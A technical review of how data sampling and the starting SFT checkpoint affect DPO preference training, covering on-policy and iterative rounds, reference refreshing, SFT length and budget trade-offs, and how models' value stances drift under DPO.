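In their 2025 paper on sampling quality, Kim, Bai and colleagues work out how strongly one step of DPO changes a response that does appear in the data. Let $q(y)$ be the frequency of response $y$, $W(y)$ its true win rate against the responses it is paired with, and $W_\theta(y)$ the win rate implied by the model. Then

$$\text{change in implicit reward} \;\propto\; q(y)\,\big[W(y) - W_\theta(y)\big]$$

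The formula assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and leaves out the effect of updates for other responses. When the checkpoint is its own reference, the implied win rate starts at one half for every response. A better response can then receive a weaker signal because it is rare. For example, a response that wins 90% of the time but makes up 1% of the data receives a signal of 0.004, while one that wins 60% of the time and makes up 20% of the data receives 0.02.

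For on-policy data, the frequency of a response is its probability under the checkpoint. In a tabular model, the expected first push on its logit is

$$2\beta\, \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(W(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

This has the same form as the reinforcement learning gradient, with the win rate in place of the reward. On-policy sampling therefore brings back the flat region that DPO avoids when its data are off-policy. Unlike on-policy data, which cover the responses that the model already writes, off-policy data can contain responses that it should write but doesn't.

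Best-of-K sampling is a compromise in which the developer draws $K$ responses from the model and uses the best one in the preference pair. Kim, Bai and colleagues analyse it in a toy model where each response is a number and the policy is a normal distribution. If the average response is five standard deviations from the ideal one and $K$ is large, the loss has about 13 times as much curvature as with ordinary sampling, which should speed up training. If the model is already close to the ideal, best-of-K sampling reduces the curvature by at least a quarter.

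### Fresh samples in every round

Once a model has improved a little, it generates better responses, and training on new pairs sampled from it can improve it further. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much this helps. In each round, the current model generates a batch of response pairs, an annotator labels them, and DPO finds the policy that minimises the loss on that batch. The original checkpoint remains the reference throughout.

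For a log-linear model, coverage can be defined as the smallest $C$ such that, in every direction, the target policy's features vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampling policy's. If the sampling policy's responses hardly differ in some direction, the data contain little information about that direction. When the sampling policy's weights are a distance $r$ from the target weights, $C$ can be as large as $e^{2r}$, so every round that moves the model closer to the target also makes the next batch more informative.

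The table gives the number of pairs needed to bring the weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, when the starting weights are at most $R$ from it. The example ignores constants and smaller logarithmic factors, and uses $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Data | Pairs needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All from the first checkpoint | $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case | 1,000,000 |
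| Fresh samples each round | the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \log(R/\varepsilon)$ | 39,000 |

These rates depend on strong assumptions: the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the features are fixed, the model class contains the target, and the target's own responses vary in every feature direction. Beta must also be of order $1/R$, which amounts to bounded rewards. Under these conditions the loss is convex and each round minimises it exactly, so the initial weights have no lasting effect. The starting checkpoint still matters because it serves as the reference and generates the first batch.

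Fresh sampling doesn't make up for a very poor starting checkpoint, because both methods need about $C$ pairs before they learn anything reliable. The on-policy theorem also requires every batch to contain at least that many pairs.

Kim, Yun and colleagues tested the prediction on the Reddit summaries with an SFT version of a small Pythia model. One set of runs sampled new pairs in each of five rounds, while the other made five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, win rate and reward rose steadily with the fresh data, but performance declined after the first pass with the fixed data. All the pairs came from the model at some stage of its training, so the experiment compares older samples with newer ones and does not test outside data. The runs with fresh data also used five times as many different pairs, which may explain part of the gain.

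With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three passes over fixed data raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%, while three rounds of fresh data instead raised it to 45.4%. A single fresh round reached 39.8%, so the advantage of fresh data appeared after the model began sampling from its improved versions.

### Refreshing the reference

Developers who repeat DPO often use each round's result as both the next starting checkpoint and the next reference. Kim, Yun and colleagues advise against changing the reference, because each round then applies the full effect of the reward again. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $K$ rounds is

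$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is also the optimum of a single run with beta divided by $K$. The table shows the probability this optimum gives the best response in the earlier example, which has three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and a beta of 1.

| Rounds | First checkpoint (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | First checkpoint (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
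| 1 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.997 |

The two starting points become almost indistinguishable, but the model also loses nearly all variety. Long responses can take more rounds to reach this point. If the first checkpoint puts the best response 100 units of log-probability below a rival, a reward advantage of 1 at a beta of 0.1 narrows the gap by 10 units per round.

In the toy model of Kim, Bai and colleagues, whose data can contain any response, the share of the first checkpoint's error that remains after $t$ rounds is

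$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

Here $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the checkpoint's responses. With beta at 0.1 and a variance of 1, about 5% of the error remains after one round. With a variance of 0.01, 83% remains after one round and 33% after ten. A checkpoint whose responses vary little therefore influences the result for more rounds.

The variance shrinks by the same factor, so the model ends up giving only the best response. Kim, Bai and colleagues count this as convergence to the true model, but Kim, Yun and colleagues call it collapse, because the model no longer reproduces how often people prefer one response to another. Which description fits depends on whether a developer wants the single highest-reward answer or a range of good ones.

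Their experimental evidence for harm is modest. They ran REBEL, a method that fits reward differences and refreshes its reference each round, on the same Llama model. The model's length-corrected win rate peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. A version that subtracts the reward already learned was still improving after five rounds, when it reached 44.1%.

### Convergence, cycles and collapse

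Real pipelines often fall between these extremes, mixing old and new data and moving the reference only part of the way. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues describe such rounds with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference follows the current model, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for the previous round's result. $\lambda$ is the share of responses sampled from the current model, and the rest come from a fixed source. TR-DPO, which updates its reference while training on a fixed dataset, resembles the case with $\alpha$ near 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.

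Chen and colleagues prove their main results for IPO, whose optimum has an explicit formula, and report the same qualitative conclusions for DPO. With beta as the multiplier of the KL penalty, one round of IPO gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \mu_t(j)\,P_{ij}\Big)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and $\mu_t$ is that round's sampling distribution. The rounds converge to the same policy from any starting policy with full support if

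$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\| < 1$$

The norm is the largest factor by which the matrix, with one half subtracted from every entry, can stretch a vector. Convergence is more likely with a small $\alpha$, a large $\beta$ and plenty of outside data. The endpoint still depends on the fixed reference, so if that reference is the first checkpoint, that checkpoint will always have some influence.

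Cycles can appear when preferences contradict each other, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose each of three responses beats the next with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + a$. Starting near equal probabilities, but not exactly at them, the policy keeps oscillating if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

The table shows what this means when each response wins 70% of the time and all samples come from the current model. These betas aren't directly comparable with DPO's, because IPO uses win probabilities where DPO uses rewards.

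| Reference | Oscillates if beta is below | Certain to converge if beta is above |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.115 | 0.173 |
| Mostly refreshed ($\alpha = 0.9$) | 0.26 | 1.73 |
| Fully refreshed ($\alpha = 1$) | any value | never |

Consistent preferences lead to collapse instead. Chen and colleagues assume a ranking in which preferences get stronger as responses get further apart. Under this assumption, the top response's probability tends to 1 if the reference is fully refreshed. With a partly fixed reference, collapse is never complete, but the top response can still end up with nearly all the probability if $\lambda/[\beta(1-\alpha)]$ is large. A model that favours the top-ranked responses also samples them more often, which widens their advantage in the next round.

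Under these assumptions, repeated rounds tend to erase differences in how much probability the first checkpoints gave to each response. But the assumptions include exact win rates for every response, however rare. A real round draws only a few responses per prompt, so a good response with a probability of one in a million will probably never appear in the data. Two checkpoints whose samples miss different responses can then collapse onto different responses, each the best of those sampled from that checkpoint. Repeated rounds could therefore amplify the effect of the first checkpoint's omissions, even while they erase the differences in probability among the responses it does write.

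Chen and colleagues simulated 3,000 rounds on preferences built from human ratings in HelpSteer, with four responses to each prompt. The simulations tracked the probabilities of the four responses, with no language model or shared weights. Larger values of $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ produced stronger oscillation in the 118 cyclic cases and lower entropy in the 4,924 consistently ranked ones. Cycles were possible because the researchers chose a rating category, such as helpfulness, at random for each pair of responses, so these counts don't show how often real judgements are cyclic.

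### Source against quality

Replacing outside responses with the model's own usually changes their quality as well as their source. Kim, Bai and colleagues replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the starting checkpoint's best samples, as scored by a reward model. The model trained on the new data won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained from the same checkpoint on the original data. This small gain could be due to the quality of the new chosen responses rather than their source.

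Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated the two more carefully. They started every run from the same SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on UltraFeedback prompts. In one experiment, they kept the average quality of the chosen responses constant and mixed in rejected responses sampled from the checkpoint. The table shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and two accuracy scores, averaged over three runs. The starting checkpoint's win rate was 12.7%.

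| Quality of chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0% | 34.5% | 80.8% | 58.6% |
| High | 10% | 39.4% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| High | 20% | 39.2% | 81.9% | 56.4% |
| Low | 0% | 25.8% | 79.3% | 56.1% |
| Low | 10% | 27.7% | 80.0% | 56.2% |
| Low | 20% | 27.4% | 79.6% | 56.2% |

Including a small share of the model's own (on-policy) responses in the preference data raised the win rate by about 5 points when the chosen responses were good and 2 points when they were poor. Without any on-policy data, moving from poor to good chosen responses raised the win rate by nearly 9 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplify the benefit of good chosen responses but can't replace them. They kept the on-policy share to at most 20%, citing reports that larger shares make training unstable, so the experiment doesn't compare fully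 on-policy with fully off-policy data.

A second experiment used only existing responses and varied one side of each pair at a time. When the rejected response was always the worst available, improving the chosen response from low to best quality raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whatever the quality of the rejected one. These win rates were all below the 39.4% achieved by the mixture with 10% on-policy data. A rejected response's match with the checkpoint may therefore matter more than its quality.

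Good chosen responses could have an advantage partly because they match the starting checkpoint better. The responses came from several models, so those of different quality may also differ in how likely the checkpoint was to write them. Measuring the log-probability of the responses at each quality level under the starting checkpoint would help to separate the effect of quality from the effect of match.

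Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the optimum is exactly $\pi_w$, the distribution of the chosen responses. This has been taken as a reason to expect that DPO can't produce responses much better than the chosen ones. At the usual small betas, however, the formula allows it. Suppose there are only two possible responses, which the reference model finds equally likely, and the better one makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones. At a beta of 0.1, the optimum gives the better response over 3,000 times as often as the other, compared with 1.5 times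 as often among the chosen responses.

DPO becomes much more like SFT if the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model writes every rejected response during training. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over a model's own responses is zero, because its probabilities sum to one. When the margins are small, the updates against the rejected responses therefore cancel on average, leaving the SFT gradient on the chosen responses and a weak pull towards the reference. In tests by Pan and colleagues, this version of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback, against 35.8% for further SFT on the same chosen responses.

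## Experiments on how much fine-tuning should come before DPO

Developers using DPO have to decide how long to run SFT first and how many examples to collect for each stage. The most direct way to study this is to save several SFT checkpoints, run DPO from each and compare the results.

Starting checkpoints can be compared by their final score after DPO, their gain from DPO or the variety of their outputs, and the best checkpoint may depend on which measure is used. Suppose DPO improves one checkpoint from 40 to 50 points and another from 48 to 52. The first gains more, but the second is the better model to release. The second might also give almost the same answer every time, which would make it a poor start for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by comparing its own attempts.

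### Training for more epochs

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) varied the length of SFT for models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code. They trained Qwen3-4B for up to five epochs (passes over the data) on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model. A judge model had already removed the incorrect answers from this data. They then ran DPO from checkpoints saved after different numbers of epochs, with beta set to 0.1.

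Each test item pairs vulnerable code with its patched version. The model has to find the flaw in the first and recognise that the second no longer has it. It makes eight attempts at each of 985 items, and the main score is the average share of attempts that get both versions right.

Starting DPO from the epoch-5 checkpoint instead of the epoch-1 checkpoint raised this score by 34.9% in relative terms. The best DPO model scored 16.9%, so the run from epoch 1 must have scored about 12.5%, which is 4.4 percentage points lower. Developers of general chat models usually run SFT for only one or two epochs before DPO, which would have been too little on this task.

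In a much smaller model, the difference was in the same direction but very small. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They had 283,011 training examples and used the same preference pairs, beta and DPO learning rate for every starting checkpoint. The table shows accuracy on development data. The three-epoch score before DPO comes from a separate comparison in the same paper.

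| Training | Before DPO | Best result with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | – | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.24% | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.87% | 90.05% |

The longer SFT run gave the higher final score but the smaller gain, about 0.2 points compared with 0.5 for the shorter run. Each result comes from one run, and Feng and Yang picked the best epoch using the same development data. With 40,430 examples, the standard error of each score is about 0.15 points, so the order of the last two rows could be due to chance.

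There is a bigger problem with using this experiment as evidence about DPO. The model chooses between two labels, with logits $z_c$ for the correct one and $z_i$ for the incorrect one. The SFT loss and the DPO loss, as Feng and Yang write it without a reference model, are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z_c - z_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(z_c - z_i)\big)$$

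In this set-up, the DPO and supervised training signals are identical when beta is 1. With Feng and Yang's beta of 0.2, the DPO push on each example fades more slowly as the model becomes confident, but it has the same direction. They suggest that DPO worked without SFT because its signal closely resembled the supervised one; in fact, the two differed only in scale. The small gain after nine epochs could come simply from further training at a lower learning rate.

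The second task was real text generation, with GPT-2 continuing Shakespeare's sonnets. Outputs were scored by character overlap with the original. DPO raised the score of a checkpoint trained on all 131 training poems from 41.75 to 41.94, and that of a checkpoint trained on about half of them from 41.46 to 41.74. Again the better checkpoint had the higher final score but gained less. However, the two runs used different preference pairs, and the scores come from only 12 poems.

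### What else changed with the checkpoint

In the security experiment, the later checkpoint was already better before DPO. Qwen3-4B scored 7.5% without further training, and the SFT model in the final comparison, presumably the one from epoch 5, scored 15.0%. SFT thus added 7.5 points, and DPO added about 2 more.

DPO added more at epoch 1 than at epoch 5 if the epoch-1 model scored below 10.6% before DPO, and less if it scored above that. Either is plausible for a model one epoch away from one that scored 7.5%, so we can infer little from the 34.9% improvement about how much DPO added.

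Li and colleagues describe sampling eight responses to each query from the SFT model and pairing correct responses with incorrect ones. The released DPO pairs come from the epoch-5 model. If every run used these pairs, they were on-policy for the epoch-5 start and off-policy for the epoch-1 start, which could also account for some of the difference in score.

Sampling new pairs from each checkpoint would remove the mismatch but change the data. A query yields a pair only if the eight responses include at least one correct and one incorrect answer. If the model answers a query correctly with probability $p$, the chance of this is

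$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 34% when $p$ is 0.05 and 57% when $p$ is 0.10. A weak checkpoint would therefore provide pairs for fewer queries, leaving less training data for DPO.

The SFT learning rate, which fell linearly over the five epochs, may also matter. If the checkpoints come from a single run, as their labels suggest, the epoch-1 model stopped while the learning rate was still high. A separate one-epoch run that lowered the rate to zero might have produced a better starting point. The experiment would then be comparing an interrupted SFT run with a completed one, which doesn't directly show how many epochs a developer should plan.

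A shrinking DPO gradient probably didn't hold back the epoch-1 run. In the loss as Li and colleagues write it, each log-ratio is averaged over the tokens of the response. At a beta of 0.1, even a very large margin of 1 per token would only reduce the sigmoid factor in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.475.

### ORPO from the same checkpoints

Li and colleagues also trained with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which adds a preference term to an SFT loss on the chosen response and uses no reference model. Starting from the epoch 5 checkpoint instead of epoch 1 raised ORPO's score from about 13.2% to 15.1%, a relative gain of 14.5%. ORPO scored higher than DPO when both started from the early checkpoint, but lower when they started from the late one.

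Li and colleagues conclude that DPO depends more on good SFT than ORPO does. A simple possible reason is that ORPO's loss includes an SFT term, so an ORPO run that starts from the epoch 1 checkpoint continues the SFT that the checkpoint missed. But the two methods also used different data. A teacher model wrote the ORPO pairs, so they did not have to change with the checkpoint, whereas the DPO pairs came from the model's own responses.

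The ORPO difference is smaller but easier to interpret. ORPO uses the starting checkpoint only for the initial weights, so the 1.9-point difference between its two runs must come from those weights. In DPO, the checkpoint was also the reference model and may have determined how well the data matched it. The 4.4-point difference in DPO could come from any of these three factors, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

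ORPO added only about 0.2 points to the epoch-5 model, well within sampling error. After five epochs of SFT, more SFT with a preference term seems to help very little.

### Reinforcement learning and the variety of answers

Extra SFT stopped helping after fewer epochs when reinforcement learning came next. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In the same study, the model's score after GRPO was 9.1% lower when GRPO started from the epoch 5 checkpoint than when it started from epoch 3. Starting GRPO without any SFT was clearly worse than starting from either checkpoint.

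The gains can be estimated from other results in the paper. A GRPO run on a reduced dataset reached 16.0%, a relative gain of 15.7% over its starting checkpoint, the epoch-3 model, which must therefore have scored about 13.8%. The standard GRPO run reached 18.8%. The figures below assume that the comparison between epochs used the same standard set-up.

| Start and method | Before | After | Gain |
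|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 3, GRPO | 13.8% | 18.8% | 4.9 |
| Epoch 5, GRPO | 15.0% | 17.1% | 2.1 |
| Epoch 5, DPO | 15.0% | 16.9% | 2.0 |

Two more epochs of SFT improved the checkpoint by about a point and cut GRPO's gain by more than half. When started from the epoch 5 checkpoint, GRPO finished almost level with DPO. GRPO's advantage over DPO in the paper's main comparison therefore depends on the starting checkpoint as well as the method. The reference model did not affect GRPO's results, because the GRPO runs had no KL penalty.

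Li and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of exploration. A heavily fine-tuned model that repeats one line of reasoning will often get the same reward for every answer in a group, so the gradient for that prompt vanishes. In one example, a program failed to check whether memory allocation had succeeded. The GRPO model that started from epoch 3 found the flaw because its reasoning covered a failed allocation, while the one that started from epoch 5 missed it.

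DPO also needs varied answers if its pairs come from the model, but only when the developer collects those pairs. They remain available even if the model's answers later become uniform. This may be why the fifth epoch did not harm DPO.

Li and colleagues measure variety by how many test items the model solved at least once in eight attempts. Dividing the average score by this figure gives the success rate on those items. Each method in the table started from the checkpoint that suited it best, which was epoch 3 for GRPO and epoch 5 for the other two. The GRPO row shows the final version, which was trained with more detailed rewards than the standard run.

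| Model | Average score | Solved at least once | Success rate on solved items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.5% | 22.2% | 34% |
| SFT | 15.0% | 34.6% | 43% |
| DPO | 16.9% | 40.3% | 42% |
| ORPO | 15.1% | 36.2% | 42% |
| GRPO | 21.1% | 47.0% | 45% |

DPO's improvement came from solving more items, while the success rate on each solved item stayed about the same. The DPO models also solved more items at least once as the number of SFT epochs increased, whereas the GRPO models solved far fewer after too much SFT. By this measure, longer SFT did not reduce useful variety in the DPO models' outputs. But the measure counts only correct answers, so a model could score well even if its writing became less varied.

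### Starting without SFT

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) tested DPO on pretrained models with no SFT. The experiments used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving primary-school mathematics problems. The 1B and 3B models improved little or not at all on any task. The 8B model eventually improved on summaries and instructions as the number of preference pairs grew, but improved only modestly in mathematics. SFT on the same pretrained models improved results steadily at every size.

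In a further experiment with the 8B model, Raghavendra and colleagues fixed the total at 10,000 training examples and assigned 0, 100 or 1,000 of them to SFT, leaving the rest as preference pairs. Giving SFT less than a tenth of the examples improved results on GSM8K by 15% to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually. The runs with SFT did better despite having slightly fewer preference pairs.

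The same pattern appeared in experiments with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. The need for some SFT is therefore not specific to the DPO loss.

Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the answers to GSM8K problems to see what SFT had changed. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the instructions asked for steps. DPO alone made it reason in steps more often, but it did not follow the required format, and its accuracy hardly improved. With 1,000 SFT examples before DPO, the model learned the format and solved many more problems.

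Raghavendra and colleagues think the pretrained model was a poor reference because the desired answers differ greatly from what it would produce, and DPO tends to penalise large departures from the reference. After SFT, the reference already produces answers in the desired style. As evidence for this explanation, they found that lowering beta, which weakens the penalty, slightly improved mathematics results when DPO started from the pretrained model.

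The initial weights could explain the same results. Suppose the pretrained model gives a worked solution a log-probability of −150 and a one-word answer −3. If DPO raises the worked solution's log-probability by 20, the model will still answer with one word. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two responses in each pair. If both are written in steps, the shared format contributes little to that difference, so DPO may teach it only weakly. SFT directly raises the probability of the whole solution, including its format.

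A smaller beta would help under either explanation, because it lets the margin grow further. Raghavendra and colleagues changed the initial weights and the reference together, as an ordinary pipeline does. Starting from the SFT model while keeping the pretrained model as the reference would separate their effects. If the mathematics score stayed high, the weights would be the more likely cause.

### Dividing a fixed budget

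Some SFT before DPO is useful, but every SFT example a developer pays for leaves less money for preference pairs. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with budgets of up to 20,000 examples. They allocated all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the budget to SFT and trained for two epochs at each stage.

With fewer than about 1,000 training examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger datasets, results improved as the share of preference pairs grew, provided that some SFT examples remained. The recommended ratio is around three preference pairs to one SFT example.

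This result is compatible with the security study, where longer SFT helped, because the extra epochs reused existing examples and did not reduce the budget for preference data. A developer can apply both results by collecting relatively few SFT examples and training on them until the checkpoint stops improving.

One comparison goes further than the trade-off. On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, a budget of 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. The numbers of examples were:

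| Budget | SFT examples | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The larger budget contained more of both kinds of data, so a shortage of preference pairs cannot explain why results did not improve. Either the models had reached a level where more data of any kind hardly helped, or the extra SFT made DPO less effective. The first explanation is less likely if another split of the 20,000 examples did clearly better, and Raghavendra and colleagues report better results with more preference data at large budgets. This is indirect but fairly strong evidence that a model can get too much SFT before DPO.

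Preference pairs were also cheaper to produce. For the mathematics task, Raghavendra and colleagues generated their data with GPT-4o, which cost $0.0023 per SFT example and $0.0011 per preference pair. The ratio could be quite different with human annotators, because writing a good answer usually takes much longer than choosing between two.

### One preference dataset, several checkpoints

A developer who downloads an SFT model needs to know whether its score predicts its score after DPO. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared preference datasets by training eight SFT models on each. The table uses TuluDPO, the best of the five public datasets they tested, and shows average scores over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

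| SFT checkpoint | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Tulu SFT | 56.6 | 59.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu SFT | 50.1 | 54.0 | 3.9 |
| SmolLM-3-3B | 46.6 | 50.9 | 4.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.0 | 48.3 | 3.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |
| Instella-3B | 43.5 | 45.6 | 2.1 |
| SmolLM-2-1.7B | 34.0 | 35.3 | 1.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33.3 | 37.6 | 4.3 |

DPO does not change the ranking of the eight models, except that the last two swap places. The correlation between the scores before and after DPO is 0.99, partly because the checkpoints differ by up to 23 points and DPO adds at most about 4. The correlation between the initial score and the gain is only about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight models. A good checkpoint is therefore likely to remain ahead after DPO, but its score does not indicate how much DPO will add.

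The models differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of SFT. The first two rows are the closest to a controlled comparison because both models had SFT on the same data. These data and the TuluDPO pairs come from Tülu 3, an open recipe for post-training. Qwen led Llama by 6.5 points after SFT and by 5.6 after DPO. Most of the difference from pretraining remained after both stages.

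The same preference dataset can also help one checkpoint and harm another. The public ORPO mixture (a dataset, not the method of the same name) raised the Llama model's average score by 2.0 points but lowered SmolLM-3-3B's by 0.9. Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix, a mixture of 190,000 pairs, by filtering the public datasets for quality. It improved all eight models by 2.5 to 6.0 points. OLMo-2-1B again overtook SmolLM-2-1.7B, so its low score before DPO was a poor predictor of how well it would do afterwards.

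### Where more SFT stops helping

In the experiments that lengthened SFT before running DPO, the longest SFT run always gave the best final score. The longest run was five epochs for the security models and nine for the GPT-2 classifier, whose DPO stage was actually a form of SFT. The final score had not begun to fall in either study, so it could still decline with longer training. DPO's gain over the starting checkpoint was less consistent. It shrank with more SFT for GPT-2, is unknown for the early checkpoint in the security study, and had almost no relation to the initial score across the eight public models.

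This appears to conflict with *Balancing the Budget*, where a few hundred or a thousand examples provided most of the benefit. The results probably differ because SFT had to teach different things. An 8B model has already seen a lot of school mathematics in pretraining, so SFT mainly taught it to write out its reasoning. Finding flaws in unfamiliar code is much harder for a 4B model, and its score roughly doubled during SFT. More SFT before DPO seems worthwhile as long as the model is still learning the task from it, and learning a format takes far less data than learning a skill.

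Longer SFT can still do harm that the final score doesn't show. Ren and Sutherland, for example, reported that the probability of the chosen responses fell further after longer SFT. The checkpoint's score before DPO can also be misleading, as it was when they ran SFT on both chosen and rejected responses.

Running DPO from several checkpoints is a more reliable way to choose between them than comparing their scores, and it can take little compute. All the SFT, DPO and ORPO training in the security study took about 16 GPU-hours, compared with about 384 for GRPO. Testing every checkpoint is much less practical when the next stage is reinforcement learning, although the choice of checkpoint clearly mattered there too.

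## Which values of the starting checkpoint survive DPO

A checkpoint brings more to DPO than benchmark scores measure. After SFT, a model may tend to support immigration when asked about it, avoid taking sides on abortion, or refuse dangerous requests. DPO could preserve, strengthen or replace these tendencies, and the developer may not notice which, because most preference data are about other things.

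In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed such tendencies through SFT and preference training. They started from four pretrained models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion.

### Measuring a model's stances

The test questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues removed the purely factual questions, grouped the rest by subject and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, 550 in all. The topics include abortion, immigration, climate action and the death penalty.

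Each saved checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. For each topic, the researchers averaged the probabilities GPT-4o gave to each label, which produced three shares that add up to 1. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

Two measures describe the change over a stage of training:

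- Drift magnitude is a stance's share at the end of the stage minus its share at the start.
- Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

If the neutral share rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and gets close to its peak after 100 of 1,000 steps, the drift magnitude is +0.2 and the drift time is 0.1.

### Stances after SFT and ordinary DPO

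Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT on WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and on Alpaca, a public dataset of synthetic instructions and answers. Neither dataset is designed to teach opinions, but they had different effects. On immigration, WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's share of neutral answers by 0.38. Alpaca raised that share by only 0.01, but raised the share of supportive answers by 0.15. The WildChat change was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps.

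These changes match the training data. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced answer. WildChat also has over five times as many training examples as Alpaca, which could explain why its effects were larger, but not why they went in a different direction.

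Preference training on UltraFeedback then changed the stances much less. The table shows drift magnitudes on three topics, presumably for the WildChat version of Llama-3-3B.

| Topic | DPO: support | DPO: neutral | DPO: oppose | SimPO: support | SimPO: neutral | SimPO: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
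| Climate action | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

No share moved by more than 0.13 under DPO. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal for all the methods they tested, but this understates SimPO's effect on climate action. The neutral share fell on every topic under both DPO and SimPO. UltraFeedback rewards helpful answers, so training on it may have removed some refusals the model had learned from WildChat.

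### Pairs that disagree about values

The small changes under DPO could mean that DPO cannot move a model's stances far from those of its starting checkpoint, or that the preference data contained little that would move them.

Bhatia and colleagues think the starting checkpoint's values survive DPO because of the preference data. They classified the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and in the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data, and found that the two responses in most pairs differ very little in stance. They differ mainly in length, tone and style, and the values they share largely cancel out of DPO's gradient.

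To test this, they built a preference dataset in which the chosen and rejected responses deliberately express different values. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two public datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two responses to each, one supporting a value and one opposing it. One version of the dataset marks all the supporting responses as chosen, and the other marks all the opposing ones as chosen. The table shows how much DPO raised the share of the preferred stance in two models previously trained with SFT on WildChat. The last row averages the published figures for all 11 topics.

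| Topic | Llama-3-3B: support preferred | Llama-3-3B: opposition preferred | Qwen3-4B: support preferred | Qwen3-4B: opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.62 |
| Climate action | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.08 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.16 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 | +0.81 | +0.16 | +0.50 |
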